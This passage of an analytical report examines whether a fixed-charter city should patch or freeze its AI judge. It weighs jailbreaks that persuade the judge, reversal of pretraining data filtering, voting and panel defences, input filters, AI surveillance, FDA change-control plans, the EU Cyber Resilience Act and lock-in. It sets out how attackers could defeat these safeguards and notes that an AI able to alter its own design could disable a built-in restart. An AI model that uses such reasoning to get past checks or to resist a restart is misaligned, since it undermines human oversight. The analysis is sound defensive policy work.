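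Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some developers cite this measure to justify releasing the weights. To see how long the protection lasts, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained specialised biological models with and without data on viral proteins in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Larger models normally predict the effects of mutations better. Without viral data, increasing model size improved predictions almost as much as usual for other proteins, but only about a third as much for viral ones.

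However, further training on the missing data restored the lost ability for about $80 of computing, even in the largest model tested. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the same safeguard in an earlier language model would cost under $100. In both cases the attacker would need suitable data as well as the weights.

Leaving knowledge out of a model's training protects a sealed model for longer, because someone who can't reach the weights can't retrain it. But an outsider may be able to supply the missing knowledge in a request. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that language models trained without dangerous information could still use it when it appeared in the text they were given. Suppose a city's founders left its landowning families out of an AI judge's training so that it couldn't favour them. A family could supply that knowledge by including a paragraph about its history and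 good works in a pleading.

### Resets, votes and surveillance

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes several protections for an institution meant to last for millions of years, including frequent resets of its AI systems to a thoroughly tested state. Resetting removes anything an AI has picked up along the way, and it lets testers concentrate on short inputs because the system never handles long ones. The charter court could start the judge afresh for each case and limit the length of pleadings. That would stop attacks that build up over many exchanges or need a great deal of text, but not a short pleading that works on the tested state itself.

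Another proposal is to have many copies decide independently and take a majority vote. Suppose each of three copies gives the wrong ruling on a certain pleading with probability *q*, and the copies' random choices are independent. The majority is wrong with probability

3*q*² − 2*q*³.

Suppose three copies of an AI judge vote on a ruling, and each independently errs with probability *q*. If *q* is 0.01, the majority is wrong only 0.03 per cent of the time. But if an attacker has found a pleading for which *q* is 0.9, the majority is wrong 97 per cent of the time, so voting makes the attack more reliable. If the judge's choice of words involves no randomness, identical copies that receive the same pleading all return the same ruling, and voting adds nothing.

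Testing may not reveal this difference. A judge that fails 1 per cent of its tests might have a 1 per cent chance of error on every pleading, or it might always fail on one pleading in a hundred. Voting nearly eliminates the errors in the first case but does nothing in the second, and an attacker looks for the pleadings on which the judge always fails. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge this limit when they note that redundancy removes uncorrelated errors.

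Voting helps against unreliable attacks. Hughes and colleagues found that a successful jailbreak worked only about 20 per cent of the time when they sent it again. With *q* = 0.2, a majority of three copies is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a majority of eleven only about 1 per cent. The court could do better by requiring all the copies to agree before it clears a home. With five copies, an attack that works on each copy 20 per cent of the time would then succeed only 0.03 per cent of the time, but one that works on each copy 90 per cent of the time would still succeed 59 per cent of the time. Attackers would have to find more reliable pleadings, which takes longer but is clearly possible, since the fixed text that FAR.AI used against Kimi K3.1 Pro worked on up to 99.4 per cent of requests.

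*AGI and Lock-in* suggests giving each copy of the model a different summary of the situation, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. If five clerks each restated a pleading in their own words for a different copy, an attack that depended on exact wording would probably fail. However, a misleading argument could still appear in all five summaries, and each clerk would gain some influence over the ruling.

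Finnveden and his co-authors also consider training weak AI systems to recognise inputs that cause trouble and keep them away from stronger systems. If an institution had to decide a case involving such an input anyway, it could pick an option that was imperfect but not catastrophic. This works well for clearance orders, because the court can leave the residents where they are. It works less well when both outcomes can do serious harm. If a landlord has cut off a family's heating in winter, setting aside the family's request as suspicious is itself harmful. The landlord could even get the request set aside by slipping something suspicious into a document that the family has to submit.

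*AGI and Lock-in* describes a more expensive measure, assigning an AI to watch each member of the population, though Finnveden and his co-authors think much less would probably be enough. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain might use cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year. For a city of 100,000 people, that comes to almost $9 billion a year. If prices fell by a factor of six every decade, the slow end of the historical range they cite, the annual cost would be about $240 million after twenty years.

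Even if the city could afford this, it would struggle to tell someone drafting an adversarial pleading from someone drafting an ordinary one. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that a watcher may not understand what a more capable AI is doing, and that the institution might therefore have to ban all AI better than its own. A world government might manage that, but a city can't stop people elsewhere from building better models. Its residents might also reasonably object to constant surveillance, even if it was meant to protect them from unlawful eviction.

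### A panel of different judges

If identical copies share a weakness, the founders could instead train several judges separately and freeze them. Cunningham and colleagues found some support for this approach. The mistakes of their probe and a separate filter were more independent than those of two separate filters, although all of them had learned from the same kind of examples. Combining the probe with a filter also stopped more attacks than combining two filters.

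FAR.AI's comparison suggests that different defences can stop the same attacks. Using its toolkit, FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models but none for the two strongest. The two strongest models also had much better safeguards, so this doesn't show that variety alone helps.

The transfer figures from Chu and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a panel of different models helps. One of their methods worked 98 per cent of the time on the model it was developed on, and 55 per cent of the time on average on others. Suppose a litigant develops an attack on one judge of a panel of three, and it works at those rates on that judge and on each of the other two. If the results are independent, the attack wins a majority 79 per cent of the time and a unanimous ruling 30 per cent of the time. They probably aren't independent, because an attack that works on one unfamiliar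 model is more likely to work on another. If the attack always worked on both of the other judges or on neither, the unanimous figure would be about 54 per cent.

A panel is therefore worth having, mainly if its decisions must be unanimous. But a litigant who could test pleadings on all three judges would look for a pleading that persuades them all, and the panel would be as fixed a target as a single judge. Three judges will also read the charter slightly differently. If each departs independently from the founders' reading in 2 per cent of cases, at least one will do so in about 6 per cent. The court would need somebody to settle the resulting disagreements, and that person, unlike the judges, could change over the fifty years.

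### Who decides what the judge hears

The most serious objection to changeable defences is that they move the risk of drift from the judge to the filter, because the judge can rule only on what the filter lets through. Suppose that in year ten somebody hides an attack in a surveyor's report, and the court responds by training the filter to reject any report without the stamp of a registered surveyor. The rule is sensible and stops the attack, but most tenants can't afford a registered surveyor. The judge still follows the charter exactly, but almost all the evidence it sees about the condition of a building now comes from developers.

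Nobody in this example acted in bad faith. If each monthly filter update carries the same one in a thousand risk as a monthly patch to the judge, the chance of at least one such shift in fifty years is again 45 per cent. The speed of repair that makes *Rapid Response* attractive can also magnify a mistake. If a clerk mistakes a clumsy but honest pleading for an attack, the method generates a thousand more like it and trains the filter to block anyone who writes that way.

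A faction could also use the filter deliberately. Sharma and colleagues present the list of rules as an advantage because its owner can rewrite it as threats change. In a court, whoever can rewrite the list can decide whose cases the judge hears, without changing the weights or finding a jailbreak.

Still, drift is easier to contain in a filter than in the judge. Residents can read a list of rules, though they would also need to check that the filter follows it. The court can replace a filter with one newly trained from the list, without changing the founders' judge. A filter that can only hold back pleadings can't issue a forbidden ruling, although it can make one more likely by blocking one side's pleadings.

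The court could test each new filter before using it. Anthropic measured its refusal rate this way, by running the final system on a month of real traffic without letting it affect users. A month of the court's pleadings would reveal very little, because 300 pleadings at a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent would probably produce no refusals. Running the filter on an archive of 100,000 old pleadings would produce about 50 refusals, enough to show whether most came from tenants. The court could also ask the frozen judge whether a proposed filter rule breaks the charter. Somebody might hide an attack on the judge in the proposal, but a short public rule leaves much less room for one than a long pleading with exhibits.

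The filter's influence is likely to grow as the judge ages. It will have to block more attacks and perhaps explain new words, and by the last decades a much more capable AI may be deciding what an old one gets to read. The founders could limit the filter's influence by forbidding it to discard or rewrite anything, so that it could only send suspicious pleadings to a person. If it flagged 5.5 per cent of them, the rate at which Anthropic's probe passed ordinary traffic to the second stage, people would review 16 or 17 pleadings a month. For those pleadings, the founders would be relying on the reviewers' reading of the charter as well as the judge's.

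## How often to patch, if at all

The longer a court leaves its judge unpatched, the more attacks accumulate, but every patch risks some drift. A simple model can compare these risks. Its numbers are invented, but it shows which facts would settle whether and how often to patch.

### The best interval between patches

Suppose each patch stops all exploitation for the moment, and that losses then grow steadily until the next patch. After *t* months they run at *at* per month, so *a* measures how fast the danger builds up. If the court patches every *T* months, the losses in each interval come to *aT*²/2, or *aT*/2 per month on average. Each patch also does some expected harm *d* through drift, which adds *d*/*T* per month. The average monthly cost is therefore

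*C*(*T*) = *aT*/2 + *d*/*T*.

The cost is lowest where its derivative, *a*/2 − *d*/*T*², is zero. The best interval is

*T*\* = √(2*d*/*a*),

and the monthly cost is then √(2*ad*), half of it from exploitation and half from drift.

Let *a* = 1 and *d* = 8, counting losses in wrongful rulings. One month after a patch, attackers are winning wrongful rulings at a rate of one a month; after two months the rate is two a month, and so on. Each patch causes eight wrongful rulings on average. The court does best to patch every four months, at a cost of four wrongful rulings a month:

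| Months between patches | Monthly loss from exploitation | Monthly loss from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 24 | 12 | 0.3 | 12.3 |

If attacks accumulate four times as fast (*a* = 4), the best interval falls to two months and the cost doubles to eight.

The court doesn't need to find the exact interval, since patching twice or half as often as is best raises the cost by only a quarter. But its estimate of drift could be wrong by far more than a factor of two. If *d* = 8 corresponds to a 0.1 per cent chance of a goal change per patch, the best interval would be about a year for a 1 per cent chance and 12 days for a 0.001 per cent chance.

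### When never patching is best

Losses can't grow forever, because the court hears only so many cases. Suppose they level off at *s* per month. A court that never patches then loses *s* per month in the long run, and never patching is best exactly when

*s* < √(2*ad*).

After a patch, exploitation takes *s*/*a* months to climb back to its ceiling, and the patch avoids losses of *s*²/(2*a*) during that time. If that is less than *d*, patching is not worth the drift it causes, however often it is done. With *a* = 1 and *d* = 8, the threshold is a ceiling of four wrongful rulings a month. A court that expects exploitation to level off at three a month should freeze its judge, while one that expects ten should patch every four months. This threshold assumes that losses rise in a straight line and then stop rising. If they approach the ceiling gradually, each patch saves more, and the threshold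 could be nearer 2.8.

Good filters strengthen the case for freezing. Suppose the court that expected ten wrongful rulings a month installs a filter that stops nine attacks in ten. This cuts *a* to 0.1 and *s* to 1, but √(2*ad*) falls only to 1.26. The ceiling is now below the threshold, so the court should stop patching the weights. But this calculation leaves out drift in the filter, so it holds only if the filter's mistakes do little harm.

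Freezing also makes more sense when patches don't work. For example, a jailbreak that people had used on DeepSeek's old model still worked on its new one. If every patch leaves behind losses of *r* per month, never patching is best when *s* − *r* < √(2*ad*). With *s* = 10 and *r* = 7, patching could remove only three wrongful rulings a month, which is too few to justify the drift.

### What the numbers depend on

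The growth rate *a* depends on how often attackers find new attacks, how often they use them and how much harm each use does. The history of OpenBSD suggests that discoveries may slow as a system ages. If the rate of discovery fell tenfold over the first ten years, a court that began by patching every four months would by then do best to patch about once a year. Better attack programs would favor more frequent patching. Changes in the world, such as the spread of subscription rooms, also add to *a* even if nobody attacks the judge.

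The harm *d* is the chance that a patch changes the judge's goals, multiplied by the harm the changed judge does before the court corrects it. Suppose the court hears 300 cases a month and a changed judge wrongly decides a fifth of them, or 60. With a 0.1 per cent chance of change per patch, *d* is about 8 wrong decisions if the change lasts 11 years. If the court notices and reverses the change within two years, *d* falls to about 1.4 and the best interval between patches falls to 1.7 months. A court that is better at detecting drift can therefore patch more often.

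The ceiling *s* depends on the outer safeguards and on what the judge is allowed to decide. Giving the judge bigger cases raises *s*, but also the harm from drift. If *a*, *d* and *s* all double, √(2*ad*) doubles too and the choice stays the same. Bigger cases weaken the argument for freezing only if they attract more attackers, which they probably would.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that drift does a fixed amount of harm per patch, but some drift may be permanent because nobody notices it. In the example of 60 wrongful rulings a month, an unnoticed change in year one would do harm for the remaining 49 years, so *d* would be about 35 and the best interval between patches would be more than eight months. With a year left, *d* would be only 0.7 and the best interval just over a month. A court that can't detect drift should therefore be most reluctant to patch early in the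 charter's term, unless the founders are still there to notice mistakes.

Averages are also a poor guide when one event could end the charter. Suppose a single successful attack could give a faction control of the whole city. The monthly chance of such an attack is zero just after a patch and rises by 0.0125 percentage points each month, while each patch has a 0.1 per cent chance of changing the judge's goals disastrously. The same formula works for small probabilities and again gives an interval of four months. But at that interval the combined risk averages 0.05 per cent a month, or 26 per cent over fifty years. No regular timetable has a lower risk, so a city that can't accept it has to make attacks harder, make patches safer, or give the judge less power.

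Attackers may also time their attacks. If the court announces its patch dates, anyone with a secret attack has a reason to use it just before the next patch. Attacks held in reserve cause no losses, so a court that estimated *a* from several quiet years would patch too rarely.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide how much an AI medical device may change after doctors start using it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency traditionally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A significant change normally requires another application. But a law Congress passed in December 2022 lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA authorises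 the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

The FDA's current advice is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which it issued in final form that August. A plan has three parts: the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. In the previous edition (2024), which has the same title and structure, the agency recommended that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes, each with a test whose pass mark the manufacturer sets beforehand. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites.

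A manufacturer that doesn't follow its plan will probably need a new application before it can make the change, and the FDA can seize devices or ask a court to stop their sale. Rewriting the plan generally requires a new application too. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a survey of such rules, stresses that the 2025 advice gives no general permission for a device to learn by itself or for a manufacturer to replace the model freely.

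Two conditions in the U.S. Code would suit a charter court. First, a device with a plan must be safe and effective even if the manufacturer never makes any of the planned changes. A city that followed this rule couldn't open its court with a weak judge and promise to repair it later. Second, when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device because it is equivalent to an existing one, it must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. This stops small changes from gradually lowering the standard. A changed version can become the standard for later devices only after the FDA has cleared it in a new application.

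*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The developers also checked that the new version was no worse than the previous one for any of several separate groups of patients. A court could similarly check that a patch hadn't made the judge worse for tenants, even if its overall accuracy had improved.

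Few manufacturers use these plans. Only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one, or 5.4 per cent (Eglovitch 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). According to *AEGIS*, manufacturers generally lock their AI devices once they are on sale. A locked device can still become less accurate as patients and medical practice change, and the FDA's database of harmful events doesn't capture a gradual decline. The patching model suggests one reason for locking devices. If approval costs *k* per patch, the best interval between patches lengthens to √(2(*d* + *k*)/*a*), so careful review makes patches safer but less frequent.

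The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that a provider defines in advance, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* describes a proposal to add such plans to the EU's medical device rules, and warns that they cover only changes the manufacturer can foresee.

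That limit matters for security, because nobody can list next decade's attacks. The charter court could still approve a kind of repair in advance. Its plan might allow officials to retrain the judge on pleadings that had fooled it, if the new version resisted those attacks and ruled as the original did on a large set of ordinary cases. The city would have to hold a full review for any repair that went further.

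### A duty to keep repairing

European law is moving towards requiring repairs for most software. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in full from 11 December 2027. It covers products with digital elements that manufacturers place on the EU market.

The European Union will require manufacturers to deal with security flaws throughout a support period that reflects how long people can be expected to use the product. The period must be at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release or until the support period ends, whichever is later. Buyers must be able to see the month and year support will end.

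Some duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act already apply. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance on reporting says that since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, further details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available.

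The Act probably wouldn't cover a judge that a city trained for its own use. If a company sold the judge for fifty years of service, a five-year support period would be hard to justify, but the company might not have to repair the version the city bought. A manufacturer may fix flaws in only its latest version, as long as users of older versions can switch to it free of charge and without extra costs for adapting their systems. The city could then get the repair only by accepting a new judge, along with any other changes the company had made. Manufacturers may keep archives of old versions, but they must warn users about the risks of unsupported software.

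The charter court could borrow from both systems. A 24-hour deadline for responding to a known attack would suit the filter, because officials can change it quickly and restore it if they make a mistake. Changes to the weights could follow a slower plan with fixed tests.

### What should stay fixed

Some founders would refuse any change to the weights, however well it did in tests. *AGI and Lock-in* describes, without recommending it, how an institution could go further. It could forbid its AIs any reasoning that might change their values, which would end progress in philosophy. It could also halt technological and social change, so that no case arose that the founders hadn't considered. Finnveden and his co-authors hope few institutions would refuse to investigate philosophical questions in this way.

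They also see good reasons to make some things permanent. People might want basic human rights to last, and many groups might agree that nobody should ever use a weapon that could destroy civilisation. Permanence can also help people who distrust each other reach a bargain. If the city's landlords and tenants agree on a compromise, they could build a judge together to enforce it. If the judge could be patched, the bargain would be weaker, because each side would worry that the other might gain control of the patches.

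Supporters of bounded revision would let the weights change but keep the tests fixed, much as the FDA does with an authorised plan. They can point out that a judge with many known weaknesses also fails to enforce the bargain. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests a way for working AIs to stay faithful while they learn. One central source interprets the institution's goal, and supervisors check that the other AIs know roughly what it would say and intend to follow it. A working AI that meets an unfamiliar case asks the central source. The charter court could use the frozen original as this source and a patched judge to read the pleadings, so attackers could no longer submit text directly to the frozen weights.

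This arrangement also has weaknesses. If the central source is wrong, every AI that relies on it will be wrong too, so Finnveden and his co-authors suggest having several sources and settling their disagreements first. Fixed tests also go out of date. A test written in the founding year might be based on the assumption that a building of subscription rooms contains no homes, and a patch that taught the judge otherwise would then fail. Someone has to decide when a test is wrong. Requiring several people to approve each change makes that power harder to abuse, but they still have to work out the right answer themselves.

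Another approach is to make accepting correction part of the AI's goal. *AGI and Lock-in* says it is plausibly good for an institution to resist every change except those from a few sources it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The charter judge's goal would then be to apply the rules as the residents had last amended them, and retraining it after a vote would be consistent with that goal. The city might not have to retrain it, since officials could give a frozen judge the current charter with each case. That would update the rules but leave the weaknesses in the judge's weights, and attackers would have a new reason to rig a vote or mislead the judge about its result.

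People who favour strict preservation can object that a temporary majority might abolish compensation for lost homes, and those who favour openness can reply that by year fifty, most residents will never have agreed to the charter. A city could also move from one position to another. Finnveden and his co-authors note that an institution doesn't have to be perfectly stable from the start and could become more stable as it learns what it wants to preserve and how. The charter court could patch its judge fairly freely while the founders were alive to check the results, then tighten the rules. But if it ended with a strict freeze, repairs to the judge would stop just as attackers were getting much better tools.

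### Whose losses count

So far the model has counted every forbidden ruling as a loss, which assumes that the charter is worth enforcing. Suppose instead that the charter requires the eviction of anyone who criticises the city's rulers, and a tenant writes a pleading that tricks the judge into refusing such an order. The rulers see this as a security flaw to fix, but it has let the tenant's family keep its home.

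People living under such a charter might prefer a frozen judge, because a trick that worked once would keep working, so their rulers would have a reason to patch it. Freezing the weights to make the charter last could help the people who most want to escape it.

If a regime's soldiers and officials were all loyal AIs, a flaw in those AIs might be one of the few ways left to end or change the regime. *AGI and Lock-in* lists several things that have ended or changed past regimes, including foreign invasion, new technology, rebellion and the deaths of rulers. For example, the pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of all Egyptian gods but one, and the old religion gradually returned after he died. Many coups have also depended on soldiers or security forces taking part, or at least not stopping them. But an AI doesn't age, and a regime run by loyal AIs wouldn't need human supporters who might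 change sides.

Formation Research, a group that studies the risks of lock-in, proposes creating such openings on purpose. Someone could add random noise to the weights of an AI that controls a society, make it restart regularly, or design it to stop working after a certain time. Even a short interruption might give people a chance to end the lock-in permanently. Formation Research presents these as early theoretical ideas and doesn't discuss jailbreaks, but the same reasoning for adding errors to a dictator's AI may also support leaving its existing weaknesses unpatched.

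The group acknowledges that noise would probably make an AI worse at most things, including useful ones. Noise could make an AI dictator worse at controlling humans, which people would want, but it could also make a self-driving car worse at driving. The charter judge has the same problem, since a weakness that lets a tenant avoid an unjust eviction might also let a landlord carry one out.

Finnveden and his co-authors argue that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from becoming permanent. A society with a fixed chance each year of entering a state it can never leave will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 1 per cent a year, the chance is 39 per cent over 50 years and over 99 per cent over 500. By this reasoning, a decent but easily exploited regime is dangerous because someone worse could use the weakness to take power permanently.

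An attack works for anyone who has it, but the people who most need it may not be the first to find it. A property company can spend far more than a tenant on searching for attacks and keep what it finds secret, though anyone can copy a published attack. A faction that used a weakness to take control of the court would also have a strong reason to fix that weakness afterwards, so it might benefit only the first group to use it on a large scale.

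A vote or an expiry date gives residents a way out that doesn't depend on who has found an attack. It has to be safe from the AI, since Formation Research concedes that a built-in restart would fail if the AI could alter its own design. The rulers could also cancel the vote or extend the term. Residents lose little when the court repairs its judge if they can still change the charter by lawful means, but otherwise each repair may close their only way out.
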